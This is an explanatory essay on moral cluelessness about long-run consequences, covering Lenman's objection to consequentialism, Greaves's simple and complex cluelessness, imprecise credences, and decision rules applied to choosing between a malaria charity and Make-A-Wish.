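# Cluelessness about the long-run consequences of our actions

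## Why unforeseeable effects seem to defeat moral judgement

Philosophers use "cluelessness" to mean our ignorance of the long-run effects of our actions, and also the worry that this ignorance leaves us with no good reason to prefer one action to another. The Global Priorities Institute was an Oxford research centre that studied how to do the most good. Its *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) asked whether we have so little evidence about the distant future that we are clueless about it, and whether this undermines our judgements about which problems to tackle first.

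A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of 100,000 lives, far more than saving one person for certain, even though nine times in ten it will save no one. Consequentialism is the family of moral theories on which what we ought to do depends only on how good the consequences are. Utilitarianism, the best-known of these theories, counts only well-being. Longtermism is the view that how good our options are depends mostly on their effects on the far future. Whether anyone can foresee such effects matters to longtermists, but also to anyone else who thinks consequences matter and sees no reason to stop counting them after a century or two.

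### Lenman's argument

Most writers on the subject are responding to James Lenman's 2000 article *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*. Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, reduces Lenman's argument to three premises. The first is that the long-run effects of our actions are entirely unknown to us. The second is that if consequentialism is true, those effects determine what we ought to do. The third is that an adequate ethical theory must be able to guide action, so it cannot posit reasons we cannot grasp. Together, the premises imply that consequentialism is not an adequate ethical theory.

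The first premise rests on how easily we change who gets born. Chappell, adapting an example of Lenman's, imagines a doctor who, centuries ago, saved the life of a pregnant woman. The act seems plainly good, but Hitler was among her descendants. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, a handout from a 2009 ethics course, sets out the steps of the argument. An action is identity-affecting if it changes which people ever exist. Killing someone or having a child is plainly identity-affecting, and a very large number of trivial acts are among the causes of acts like these. Every person whose existence depends on an action goes on to act and perhaps to have children, who act in turn, so the consequences are massive and nobody can trace them. Those we can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total.

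The handout also contains an argument for Lenman's conclusion that doesn't use the premise about guidance. By starting the Holocaust, Hitler changed the identities of a huge number of the people born later. If the right action is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly tell whether he acted wrongly. But we can tell, so consequentialism is false.

All this applies to trivial acts as well as dramatic ones, as an example from Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) suggests. Suppose you stop to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of you are in slightly different places at slightly different times than you would have been. You delay some people by a few seconds and let others through sooner, and they do the same to people you never meet. Some of those people were going to conceive a child that day. A delay of even a few seconds is overwhelmingly likely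 to change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything this child does, and everything that follows from it, is now among the consequences of your help, and most people do many things in a lifetime that matter more than helping someone across a road.

### Fading and cancelling

G. E. Moore saw the difficulty in 1903 and suggested a way round it. He thought that, after enough time, an action's effects survive only as trifling modifications spread over a wide area, which are unlikely to outweigh an obvious difference in the immediate results. In 1973, J. J. C. Smart said more firmly that remote consequences approach zero "like the furthermost ripples on a pond". The example of the old lady is enough to refute this. The existence of a child because of a delay at the kerb is not a trifling modification, and Greaves points out that the number of identities an action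 changes grows from one generation to the next.

One reply to the worry is that the distant effects may stay large but cancel out, the good against the bad. Tyler Cowen considers this reply adequate, at least for big actions, and Dale Dorsey finds it plausible while granting that there is no evidence for it. Greaves answers it with the theory of random walks. In a simplified case, an action has *n* distant effects, each independent of the others and worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected value of their sum, *S*, is zero, which is probably why the idea of cancelling appeals to people, but the typical distance of *S* from zero is what matters here. *S*² is the sum of the *n* squared effects, which each equal 1, and many products of two different effects, which average zero because the effects are independent. The average of *S*² is therefore *n*, and the typical distance of *S*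 from zero grows with the square root of *n*. For large *n* the average distance is about √(2*n*/π), or roughly 80 for 10,000 effects and 800 for a million.

The net effect does shrink as a proportion of all the effects, since 80 is less than one per cent of 10,000. People who say that things even out over time may have this proportion in mind, but to compare two actions we need the sum. Suppose helping the old lady cross has a value of +1, which generously makes it as large as any single distant effect. With 10,000 distant effects, helping her turns out better overall in about 50.4 per cent of cases. Real effects vary in size, and those within one person's life are surely correlated, but if they tend to run in the same direction, the sum tends to end up even further from zero. For the effects to cancel, bad ones would have to cause good ones of matching size.

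So Greaves concedes much of Lenman's case by accepting that we can never be justified in a credence significantly above 50 per cent that one act will have better actual consequences than another. Burch-Brown, in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), thinks on statistical grounds that Lenman is too pessimistic, since we have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. The toy model gives this some support. If we repeat the kind act *k* times, the foreseeable good adds up to *k*, while the noise grows only with the square root of *k*. With 10,000 distant effects per act, the foreseeable good catches up with the noise after about 10,000 repetitions. This offers some reassurance about a policy, but very little to a person at the kerb deciding on a single act. The more distant effects each act has, the more repetitions it takes for the foreseeable good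 to catch up.

### From actual to expected consequences

Greaves prefers to ask which act is subjectively better, rather than which is objectively better. One act is objectively better than another if its actual consequences over all time are better. It is subjectively better if it has higher expected value, given the agent's credences when deciding. We are clueless about which act is objectively better, but we need not be clueless about which is subjectively better, and a person choosing under uncertainty can use the subjective standard.

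Helping the old lady could conceivably start a chain of causes that leads to the rise of an additional murderous dictator in the 22nd century, where walking past would not. Walking past could also lead to the dictator where helping would not, and nothing in our evidence makes either possibility more plausible than the other. If we give each credence *p*, and the dictator's rise would make the world worse by *d*, the first possibility lowers the expected value of helping, relative to walking past, by *pd*, and the second raises it by *pd*. The two cancel exactly, whatever the values of *p* and *d*. If every unforeseeable effect has such a counterpart, the foreseeable effects alone determine which act has the higher expected value, and they favour helping.

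"Foreseeable" must be read a little broadly here, to cover any effect that we have clear overall reason to think more likely on one option than on the other, even if it is very unlikely on both. To rank two acts, we need only the difference between their expected values, and most of the unknowns cancel out when we compare them. The method is therefore less demanding than Fred Feldman suggested when he objected that working out an act's expected value is a massively demanding task.

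Greaves calls ignorance of this kind simple cluelessness: ignorance of effects that could follow from either action in precisely matching ways. (Complex cluelessness, where specific reasons on both sides resist weighing, is another matter, though Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, denies that the distinction holds.)

Lenman had anticipated the move to expected value and thought it rested on a bad principle. The two dictator stories get equal credence only because we have no more reason to believe one than the other, a relation that philosophers call evidential symmetry. Under the Principle of Indifference, evidentially symmetric, mutually exclusive propositions should get equal credence, but in its general form this principle leads to contradiction. Suppose I am about to take a book from my shelf, and you know only that its cover has a single colour. You have no evidence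 about whether it is red or not red, so your credence in red should be 1/2. But you also have no evidence about whether it is red, green, blue, yellow or some other colour, so your credence in red should be 1/5. The problem that your credence depends on how you divide up the possibilities is called the paradox of multiple partitions.

In the book example, one can say that neither division is natural, so the principle does not apply. Continuous quantities are harder to deal with. If you know only that a square has sides of up to two metres, indifference about the length gives a credence of 1/2 that the sides are under one metre. Indifference about the area, which is between zero and four square metres, gives 1/4. Length and area are both natural things to measure. Because of cases like this, many philosophers of probability have abandoned the principle and hold that constraints on credence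 come from observed frequencies or from knowledge of how a process works.

Greaves thinks they reject too much. The paradox refutes the unrestricted principle of indifference, but almost any true principle is a special case of some false generalisation, so restricted versions may still hold. We seem to rely on such versions all the time. If you know nothing about a coin except that I am about to flip it, any credence in heads other than 1/2 looks arbitrary. Medical statisticians commonly begin from a "flat" prior, a starting distribution that favours no hypothesis, and someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for believing a doctor about what a test result implies. In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), Mason reaches a similar conclusion more pessimistically, arguing that we cannot defend the principle independently but cannot do without it in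 practical rationality, so giving it up would mean losing much more than consequentialism.

As Greaves admits, nobody has stated the restricted principle, so the defence relies on our ability to recognise a good case. This seems enough for the two dictators. Each story is the other with the two actions swapped, so the case does not depend on choosing between rival ways of dividing up the possibilities. Someone who gave the first story a credence of 0.9 and the second 0.1, while admitting they had no reason to favour the first, would be making a mistake, and we need some form of indifference principle to say what the mistake is.

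Another of Lenman's objections to expected value is that our reason to save a life must be extremely weak beside the immense consequences we cannot foresee. Chappell answers that the strength of the reason depends on how much good the act does, not on how much else is at stake, so saving a child is still worth one life. Lenman also complains that expected value gives the same score to an act that we know will make no difference and to one that may be either wonderful or catastrophic. The two cases are very different, but Chappell suggests that the difference should show in our attitudes. We should feel far more anxious in the second case and want much more information, but neither response gives us a reason to choose one way or the other.

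### Would giving up consequentialism help?

If all of that fails, Lenman would have us abandon consequentialism, but we can resist this by rejecting the demand that a true theory always guide us. Chappell asks us to imagine a magic lever that must go either left or right. The fate of the world depends on its position, and we have no clue which way is safe. It would be odd to infer from our ignorance that the fate of the world does not matter. We are in an unfortunate situation that no moral theory caused.

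Moral theories other than consequentialism face this difficulty too. Shelly Kagan, Smart and Greaves all observe that any plausible theory gives some weight to the goodness of consequences, alongside considerations such as promises and rights. Anyone who accepts such a theory therefore needs a view about the consequences nobody can foresee. Lenman answers that agents should ordinarily not regard these consequences as a moral concern, and should instead try to live virtuously, with dignity and mutual respect.

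MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, doubt that anyone can draw the line this answer needs. Suppose we may ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold, and that pressing a button would bring a modest benefit but carry a risk, just below the threshold, of killing one person. Perhaps you may press it. But if you then learn that the same risk is of killing a million people, you clearly have to reconsider. The threshold must therefore depend on how bad the outcome would be, which means we again have to weigh probabilities against stakes.

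They go on to argue that the problem is worse for non-consequentialists than for consequentialists. Most non-consequentialists accept two asymmetries: reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm, and stronger than reasons to confer an equal benefit. The second asymmetry explains why it seems wrong to drive over one person trapped on a narrow path to reach five who are drowning. Suppose you gain a dollar for rolling an enchanted pair of dice, but you save a life if you roll below the average and kill someone otherwise. On ordinary non-consequentialist views you ought not to roll, because the chance of saving one person does not make up for the chance of killing another.

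Driving to the supermarket is, on this view, much like rolling the dice. Your trip alters the traffic, which affects which children are conceived and therefore who drives in later generations. The average American motorist has three or four road accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in every thousand are fatal. Over the generations, your trip can be expected to cause a great many deaths and to prevent about as many. For a consequentialist, these cancel out. But if a death you cause counts *c* times as heavily as a death you prevent, with *c* greater than 1, then *N* deaths of each kind total *N* − *cN*, which is negative and gets worse without limit as *N* grows. The asymmetry therefore removes the cancellation that rescued expected value. Harms and benefits that you merely allow carry no such penalty, so the argument implies that you should bring about as few effects as possible,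 apparently by sitting still.

MacAskill and Mogensen think non-consequentialists cannot restore the balance by saying that doing good counts for more than allowing good, by the same factor. If you can use the only vial of a drug to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five, you ought to let the five be saved. They find the conclusion that we should sit still absurd, and therefore treat it as a reason to reject one of the asymmetries, unless the argument fails elsewhere.

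In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) gives a reply similar to the reasoning about mirror images. Unruh holds that if an action does not raise anyone's risk of suffering harm, as assessed at the time of acting, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. For all you can tell, your drive to buy milk is as likely to spare any given person harm as to cause it, so the reason against doing harm has no extra weight and you may make the trip.

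MacAskill and Mogensen had already considered a related view, on which an act is justifiable to everyone if it leaves nobody worse off in expectation and somebody better off. They cite a counterexample from Frances Kamm, in which a town considers buying an ambulance whose on-board artificial intelligence will run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a greater number of patients inside. Every resident might be safer with the ambulance, yet buying it still seems wrong. The example is also awkward for Unruh, but it differs from the supermarket case in one respect. The ambulance makes each resident safer overall by adding a new and specific danger, being run over by it, whereas the drive, as far as anyone can tell, leaves each distant person's chance of every particular harm unchanged. A non-consequentialist could therefore object to buying the ambulance but not to the drive.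 The dice example would then need to be reconsidered, since it matters whether rolling the dice made the unknown victim any more likely to die.

MacAskill and Mogensen themselves favour a far more demanding escape. The argument for doing nothing relies on a contrast between a small foreseeable benefit and a vast unforeseeable harm. It loses its force against actions that aim to improve the far future, such as work to prevent human extinction, because their potential benefits are just as vast. Only such actions escape the argument, so to avoid paralysis, they write, "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". Anyone who takes this route must be able to tell which actions serve posterity, but when a plan is meant to change the course of history, we usually have specific reasons to hope for good effects and specific reasons to fear bad ones, and these reasons are not symmetrical.

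## When conflicting reasons cannot be weighed

Greaves calls this predicament complex cluelessness and gives three conditions for it. Suppose you are choosing between acts A and B. You have some reasons to think that A's unforeseeable consequences would systematically tend to be substantially better than B's, you have other reasons to think the reverse, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other. In her sense, effects can be "unforeseeable" even if you have thought about them at length. The word "systematically" excludes stories like the one about the future dictator, which rest only on the possibility that one thing leads to another.

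### The bednet case

The main example comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with the money or time they give. When Greaves was writing, charity evaluators consistently ranked the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets, at the top. In slides for a talk on the same material, Greaves gives the cost of saving the life of a child under five as $3,000, or about $50 per year of healthy life. The standard calculation counts only the deaths of young children that the nets prevent, and this benefit alone puts the charity ahead of most others.

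But saving a child also affects other people, and these effects may add up to far more than the sixty or so years of life that the child gains. The most obvious effects are on population size. The child adds one person to the population for those years and will probably have children in turn, but parents who expect their children to survive may choose to have fewer. Mogensen (2019) reviews the evidence in *Maximal cluelessness*. Many studies find that a fall in births offsets the fall in child deaths, and the Gates Foundation holds that saving children now makes the population smaller. Other studies find that births fall by less than one for each death averted, so the population grows. Some of these studies compare countries, and others use natural experiments or large surveys. These methods have different weaknesses, which makes it hard to draw a firm conclusion.

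Even if we knew that bednets increase the population, we would still have to decide whether that is good. More people put more strain on the natural world, and other species decline. But larger populations also seem to have produced more inventions, if only because they contain more inventors, and Boserup argued that population pressure in Europe's past led to better ways of producing food. We would also have to decide whether adding people with lives worth living makes the world better in itself. People who worry about overpopulation often assume that we should judge populations by their average well-being. By that standard, it can be better to add a few people who only suffer than many people whose lives are good but below average, because the few pull the average down less.

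Emily Clough raised a different worry in 2015. If foreign donors pay for front-line health services, the governments of poor countries may provide fewer of their own, and their citizens may stop demanding them. In the long run this political damage might outweigh the direct benefits to health.

The Principle of Indifference does not help here, because the reasons on each side differ in content, even if the evidence may look symmetric when described very generally as reasons on both sides with no agreed way to weigh them. The two dictator stories are the same with the names swapped, but the case for thinking the world overpopulated is not related to the opposite case in that way. Nor can we require equal credence in a claim and its negation whenever the arguments are inconclusive. If the arguments were inconclusive about whether bednets make the population grow, shrink or stay the same, each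 of these three claims would get a credence of 1/2, and the credences would add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

Worries like these affect what people do. Greaves observes that some people drawn to effective altruism give nothing because they want more confidence that their money will do good. She says others hedge and give much less than they otherwise would. She calls the feeling behind this "decision discomfort".

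### Are there any simple cases?

Yim rejects the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness because supposedly simple cases turn out to be complex when we look harder. In the case of the old lady, we might learn from research that old ladies tell their grandchildren about the kindness of strangers, that children who hear such stories grow up more charitable, and that some of them come to support effective altruism. Helping her across the road would then lead to more donations for bednets, and all our uncertainty about the effects of those donations would apply to helping her too. Most acts that affect others probably start a similar chain.

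Seeing a kind act seems more likely to encourage kindness than to discourage it, so it isn't convincing to reply that research might equally show the opposite. Yim is probably right that few acts, if any, are purely simple cases, but the distinction is still usable because we can apply it to effects as well as to whole acts. When you help the old lady, the effects of delaying strangers by a few seconds still cancel out in expectation, but your influence on her grandchildren does not.

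The answer then depends on how large the remainder is. Suppose helping her is worth 1 and raises the chance of one extra donation by one in a million. The long-run effects of that donation would have to be worse than −1,000,000 in expectation to outweigh the benefit of helping her. Someone who thinks that a donation can change the course of history may accept that they could be that bad. For them, the reply to Lenman covers far fewer everyday choices than it seemed to.

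### One number or many

A sceptic might think none of this poses a special problem. On the orthodox Bayesian view, a rational agent has a precise credence in every relevant proposition and revises it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. You settle on your credences about population and politics by whatever means you can, and then maximise expected value. Another person with the same evidence may settle on different credences and choose differently, but you can both still base your choices on consequences, and neither of you has a rational reason for discomfort. Greaves allows that this view may be right.

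Suppose, using invented numbers, that the direct benefit of a donation is 60 years of healthy life, and that its effect on population is worth either +1,000 or −1,000 such years. Your credence that the effect is good is *p*. Compared with keeping the money, the expected value of donating is 60 + 1,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*), or 2,000*p* − 940. This is positive only if *p* is above 0.47, so you should donate if your credence is 0.48 but not if it is 0.46. It is hard to believe that anyone could choose between these two credences on the evidence about fertility, ecology and the ethics of population.

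Greaves therefore explores the view that rationality requires imprecise credences in such situations. A set of probability functions, called the representor, replaces the single function. If the evidence does not conclusively favour one function over certain others, the representor includes them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the representor to a committee whose members each have exact opinions and revise them in the usual way. You hold only the views that all the members share.

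Suppose your committee has three members, whose values for *p* are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. For them, the expected value of donating is −140, +60 and +260 respectively. They disagree about which act has the higher expected value, and on this model that disagreement is what makes you clueless. If the direct benefit were 300 instead of 60, the three values would be 100, 300 and 500, and you would clearly prefer to donate.

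This kind of disagreement differs from a tie, which any small bonus would break. If we raise the direct benefit from 60 to 70, the values become −130, +70 and +270, and the committee is still divided. Similarly, a real donor who has no idea whether bednets do more good than harm in the long run would probably still have no idea after learning that each child gains another ten years.

Imprecise credences can also reflect how much evidence we have. Suppose you know that one coin is fair and know nothing about the bias of another. A precise Bayesian who relies on indifference has a credence of 0.5 in heads for both. With a representor, you can have exactly 0.5 for the fair coin and a range from 0 to 1 for the other. The precise Bayesian can answer that the two credences respond differently to evidence, since a run of heads should raise your credence in heads for the unknown coin but not for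 the fair one.

James Joyce, a leading defender of imprecise credences, thinks this answer still commits us to too much. If you spread your credence evenly over all the possible biases of the unknown coin, every number of heads in a hundred tosses, from 0 to 100, is equally likely. The probability of fewer than 17 heads is then 17/101, just above the one-in-six chance that a fair die lands on one. So you should prefer betting $100 on fewer than 17 heads to betting it on the die landing on one. Joyce doubts that anyone who knows nothing about a coin has evidence for such an exact preference.

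### Is a set any less arbitrary?

Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that replacing a single probability with a set of probabilities does not remove the arbitrariness. She uses an example of Adam Elga's in which a stranger takes three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. If you are asked how confident you are that the next thing will be toothpaste, no number looks better than its neighbours. But if you answer with a range from 0.2 to 0.8, someone can ask why it doesn't end at 0.80001.

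If you say that several ranges are rationally permissible, a believer in precise credences can equally say that several numbers are. A better answer is that the edges of the range are vague, so that probability functions count for less the closer they are to the extremes. Carr replies that once the functions have weights, we can average them into a single probability function. She suggests that the weights are the agent's credences about which credences the evidence supports. On her view, you can have a precise credence and be uncertain whether it is the rational one. You could therefore prefer the bet on the coin to the bet on the die, as Joyce's argument requires, while doubting that the opposite preference would be a mistake.

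Defenders of imprecision can answer that the weights are no easier to choose than the numbers were. If the arguments about population conflict and we cannot weigh them, we will also struggle to say how much each way of weighing them should count. If forced, you could name a number. This would show that you prefer it to other numbers, but not that you should prefer it to suspending judgement. Carr deliberately offers no account of which precise credences are rational, because she thinks we should withhold judgement on that question.

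Being unsure where a range begins or ends also causes fewer problems than choosing an arbitrary number. In the bednet example, the result is the same whether the range starts at 0.38 or 0.4, whereas choosing a single number between 0.4 and 0.6 determines the result. The objection is stronger if the uncertain edge is near 0.47.

Supporters of precision also point to forecasters, whose exact probabilities for political events are clearly more accurate than chance. This is a good reason not to use very wide probability ranges for next year's elections. It is a much weaker reason to avoid them for the effects of a bednet over many centuries, where no forecaster has a track record.

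A stranger difficulty, known as dilation, arises when we learn something. Roger White imagines taking a claim about which you know nothing and writing whichever is true, the claim or its negation, on the heads side of a fair coin. The other goes on the tails side, and paint covers the marks that show which side is which. Before the toss, your credence in heads is 1/2. Then you see the claim facing up. The coin has landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads now spans the same range as your credence in the claim, from 0 to 1. Seeing the negation would have had the same result, so you knew beforehand that you would lose your precise credence whatever you saw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes this less puzzling with the help of the committee. People who disagreed about the claim would all begin with 1/2 for heads, and after the toss they would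 quite reasonably disagree about heads too. (Elga's own objection, that imprecise agents may pass up a sure gain over a pair of bets, concerns rules for choosing more than the model of belief.)

### How wide should the set be?

The donor is clueless only if the range for *p* extends to both sides of 0.47, so whether the donor is clueless depends partly on what determines the range's width. Under White's Chance Grounding Thesis, your credence in a proposition should span every objective chance that your evidence leaves open. Mogensen sets out a counterexample from Joyce. Someone draws a coin at random from an urn. The coin has a black side and a grey side, and all you know about its bias is that for every coin in the urn with a chance *b* of landing grey, there is another with a chance of 1 − *b*. The chance that your coin lands grey could be almost anything. But each pair of coins averages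 1/2, so your credence in grey should be exactly 1/2, and the thesis is false.

The urn is much like the two dictator stories. If every function in the representor gives matching stories equal credence, the stories cancel, and imprecision does not bring back the problem of simple cluelessness. Nobody has found such a pairing for the arguments about bednets.

Very wide credences also make it impossible to learn. Suppose your credence in a hypothesis spans everything from 0 to 1, and you get evidence that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. A starting credence of 0.01 rises to about 0.09, but one of 0.001 rises only to about 0.01. Since the range includes starting credences arbitrarily close to 0, it stays as wide as before. Carr adds that if only known chances could justify a narrower range, almost all our uncertain credences would span everything from 0 to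 1, because we rarely know the exact chances, even for a coin toss.

The range should therefore often be narrower than the thesis implies, but Joyce offered no rule to replace the thesis. Mogensen thinks that we still have no plausible and tractable theory of how imprecise credences should respond to evidence. Even if we had such a theory, we might misapply it, because we cannot always know what our evidence is. In practice, one can begin as a precise Bayesian would and, wherever the choice between several functions seems arbitrary, keep them all. But two careful people may disagree about which choices are arbitrary, and only one of their ranges may include 0.47.

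### What a clueless agent may do

When the probability functions in the representor rank acts differently, we can no longer simply maximise expected value. Greaves considers three criteria of permissibility that could replace this rule. The liberal criterion, better known as the maximality rule, permits an act unless some other available act has higher expected value on every function. In the example with three functions, keeping the money has higher expected value on one and donating has higher expected value on the other two, so both acts are permissible. The restrictive criterion permits an act only if no other available act has higher expected value on any function, so in the same example neither act is permissible.

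Under the supervaluational criterion, an act is determinately permissible if no other available act does better on any function, and determinately impermissible if on each function some other act does better. Otherwise, as with both options in the example, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible. The paper's accepted manuscript has "all" instead of "any" in the first condition. Taken literally, this would make both options determinately permissible, which contradicts the paper's conclusion. In the slides, Greaves requires a determinately permitted act to maximise expected value on all the functions, which is equivalent to the version with "any".

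Greaves then asks which criterion can explain decision discomfort. Buridan's ass stands between two equally good bales of hay, finds no reason to prefer either, and starves. Most of us would pick one without discomfort, so cluelessness must involve more than being forced to choose arbitrarily. Yet the liberal criterion permits both of the donor's options, which seems to put the donor in the ass's position. The donor, unlike the ass, is not indifferent, since ten extra years of life did not settle the donor's choice, whereas an extra wisp of hay would settle the ass's. But this difference concerns the donor's preferences, and on the liberal criterion neither choice is wrong.

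Much more also depends on what the donor does. In the slides, Greaves considers using these stakes to explain the discomfort without imprecise credences. On this explanation, the agent has to choose arbitrarily among several permissible credence functions, and knows that the choice matters a great deal. Greaves's misgiving is that each choice is "ratifiable", meaning that whichever function the agent adopts, the agent will then judge the act it recommends to be best.

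On the restrictive criterion, every option open to the donor is wrong. In familiar moral dilemmas, each option involves something terrible, such as killing one captive or letting a whole group die, so it is easy to see why the choice would be distressing. The donor's options need not be terrible in any way except that the criterion forbids them. If both are forbidden and nothing else can be said about the choice, the donor may as well pick one, like someone faced with the bales.

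Greaves thinks the supervaluational criterion better explains the discomfort. The agent wants to do what is permissible and must do something definite, but there is no definite fact about what is permissible. She also can't tell herself that her options have the same moral status, because being indeterminately permissible is arguably not a moral status as being permitted, required or forbidden is. In the example, each function ranks one of the two options above the other, so it is determinate that one is required and the other forbidden, but indeterminate which is which. Greaves offers this only as the most promising account she knows of. The philosopher J. Robert G. Williams, who calls the discomfort "angst", argues that knowing your act to be indeterminately permissible is not enough to produce it.

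### Everyday choices

Greaves also doubts whether the three conditions explain the discomfort, because ordinary decisions satisfy them too. A government may have to decide whether to go to war, or whether to raise taxes to pay for schools. Individuals have to choose a degree course or a job, and decide whether to have children or give up caffeine. There are good reasons on each side and no standard way to weigh them, yet most people decide somewhat arbitrarily and are not especially bothered. We tend to think that someone who cannot decide whenever the arguments are inconclusive has a psychological problem. Perhaps effective altruists who feel paralysed are also overreacting. If not, something else must be causing their discomfort, possibly something outside the framework of imprecise credences. In the slides, Greaves adds that the liberal or the restrictive criterion may be right for cases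 with this structure after all.

Although private decisions are rarely impartial, someone who cares only about their own family can still have conflicting reasons that they cannot weigh. But people choosing a job usually think a few decades ahead at most and leave out nearly everything that makes the bednet case hard. If they tried to count the effects on every later generation, they might find choosing a job as troubling as choosing a charity.

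## Why rival causes may be impossible to rank

Choosing a charity should be easier than choosing a job, because evaluators publish estimates of what each charity achieves. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. In 2013 it let Miles Scott, a boy who had completed treatment for leukaemia, play Batman's sidekick while thousands of people lined the streets of San Francisco. The evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation saves the life of a child under five for about $4,500. The philosopher Peter Singer concludes that effective altruists will not spend their money on wishes, because saving a life is better than granting a wish. Mogensen argues that someone who wants only to do the most good, counting everyone's interests equally, need not prefer the malaria charity.

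### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen starts from the claim that long-run effects account for nearly all the difference in expected value between two gifts. Nick Bostrom, for example, used a conservative projection of the future population to calculate that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, a gift that saves one child does more harm than good in expectation if it raises the probability of extinction by more than one in ten quadrillion. Bednets presumably affect this probability, through the environment or the pace of invention, but nobody knows whether they raise or lower it.

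Mogensen thinks that such deep ignorance calls for credences spread so widely that at least one probability function in the donor's representor gives Make-A-Wish the higher expected value. He admits that he cannot prove this, but he considers the intuition strong and common enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who denies it.

The remaining premise is that we cannot rule out the maximality rule, which forbids an option only if some other option has a higher expected value on every probability function. If the rule is correct and the donor's credences are as spread out as Mogensen believes, the donor may give to either charity, though the two gifts are unranked rather than tied.

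Mogensen expects the same result for GiveWell's other top charities, because we know no more about their effects on the distant future. But giving to Make-A-Wish would no longer be permissible if the options included a third charity that beat it on every function.

### The donation case in numbers

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) give a simplified version of the choice in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. (Bracketing is their proposal to compare options only by the consequences about which we are not clueless.) The only uncertainty in this version is whether humanity will deplete its resources. Each entry in the table gives the outcome's value for the child at risk of malaria, the child with a wish, and the future, in that order.

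| Gift | Resources depleted | Resources not depleted |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 10, 0, −100 | 10, 0, 50 |
| Wish charity | 0, 1, −100 | 0, 1, 50 |

Every function in your representor assigns a probability of 0.3 to depletion if you give to the wish charity. The total value is −99 with depletion and 51 without it, so the expected value is 0.3 × (−99) + 0.7 × 51 = 6. Giving to the malaria charity might increase the population and strain resources, so the functions assign depletion a probability, *q*, anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. The total value is then −90 with depletion and 60 without it, so the expected value is 60 − 150*q*, which ranges from 15 down to −60. The malaria gift has the higher expected value only if *q* is below 0.36. Some functions in the representor put *q* below 0.36 and others put it above, so neither gift ranks above the other.

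If we count only the benefits to the two children, the malaria gift is better by 10 to 1 on every function. Once we also count effects on the future, we can no longer rank the gifts. A more effective charity would make the malaria gift better on every function again only if it raised the benefit to the child at risk from 10 to more than 76.

One donation could not plausibly raise the probability of depletion by 50 percentage points, but its effect on expected value depends on the size of the shift multiplied by the size of the stakes. The malaria gift leads by 9 on its immediate effects, and depletion would reduce the future's value by 150, so a shift of 0.06 is enough to cancel the lead. If depletion reduced it by 150 million, a shift of six in a hundred million would be enough. The example also leaves out the possibility that saving lives makes depletion less likely. If the range for *q*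 began at 0.1 to allow for this, the malaria gift's highest expected value would rise to 45, but its lowest would still be −60, so the gifts would remain unranked.

### Is the maximality rule too permissive?

The rule is attractive mainly because it avoids an arbitrary preference where the functions disagree. Its best-known difficulty comes from a pair of bets devised by Adam Elga. You know that someone will offer you both bets on the same claim, one right after the other. Bet A wins $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

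If your credence in the claim is *p*, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25*p* dollars, which is positive when *p* is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of 25*p* − 10, which is positive when *p* is above 0.4. At least one of these conditions always holds, so a person with a precise credence who maximises expected value never refuses both bets. But suppose your credences run from below 0.4 to above 0.6. Bet A then has a negative expected value on some functions in your representor, and bet B has one on others. The maximality rule therefore lets you refuse the first bet and then the second, even though taking both would guarantee you $5.

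If you had to decide about both bets at once, the rule would not allow you to refuse both, because taking both is better than taking neither on every function. The loss arises only when you decide about one bet at a time. Mogensen points out that to call the two refusals irrational, we must deny that a sequence of acts is always rational if each act in it is. Denying this seems tolerable, but in practice a donor who considers gifts one at a time might turn down two projects whose long-run dangers would have offset each other.

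You can avoid the loss with a rule that compares options by the lowest expected value that any of your probability functions gives them. Suppose your credences run from 0.2 to 0.8. If you already hold bet A, keeping it alone has a lowest expected value of −$5, while adding bet B guarantees you $5, so you add it. If you have refused bet A, bet B alone has a lowest expected value of −$5, so you refuse it too and end up with nothing. Looking ahead, you see that accepting the first bet leads to $5 and refusing it leads to zero, so you accept it.

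In the donation case, this worst-case rule compares −60 for the malaria charity with 6 for Make-A-Wish, so it requires you to give to Make-A-Wish. Mogensen thinks that rationality may allow such pessimism but surely does not demand it. More strangely, the rule can require you to pay to avoid free information. It can also fail to favour an act now even though it would favour that act whether you learned that some claim was true or that it was false.

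The liberal rule, as Mogensen calls it, is stricter than maximality because it permits an option only if that option has the highest expected value on at least one function. When there are only two options, the two rules agree, so the liberal rule also permits a gift to Make-A-Wish in the original comparison. The rules can differ when the donor has a third option, such as family planning. A donor who prefers Make-A-Wish to bednets for fear of population growth should presumably like family planning even more.

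Suppose, with invented numbers, that population growth counts as a benefit under one function, so bednets score 100 and family planning scores −100. Under another function, growth counts as a harm and those two scores are reversed. Make-A-Wish scores 1 under both. The liberal rule forbids Make-A-Wish because it doesn't rank first under either function. The maximality rule permits it because neither of the other two scores higher under both functions.

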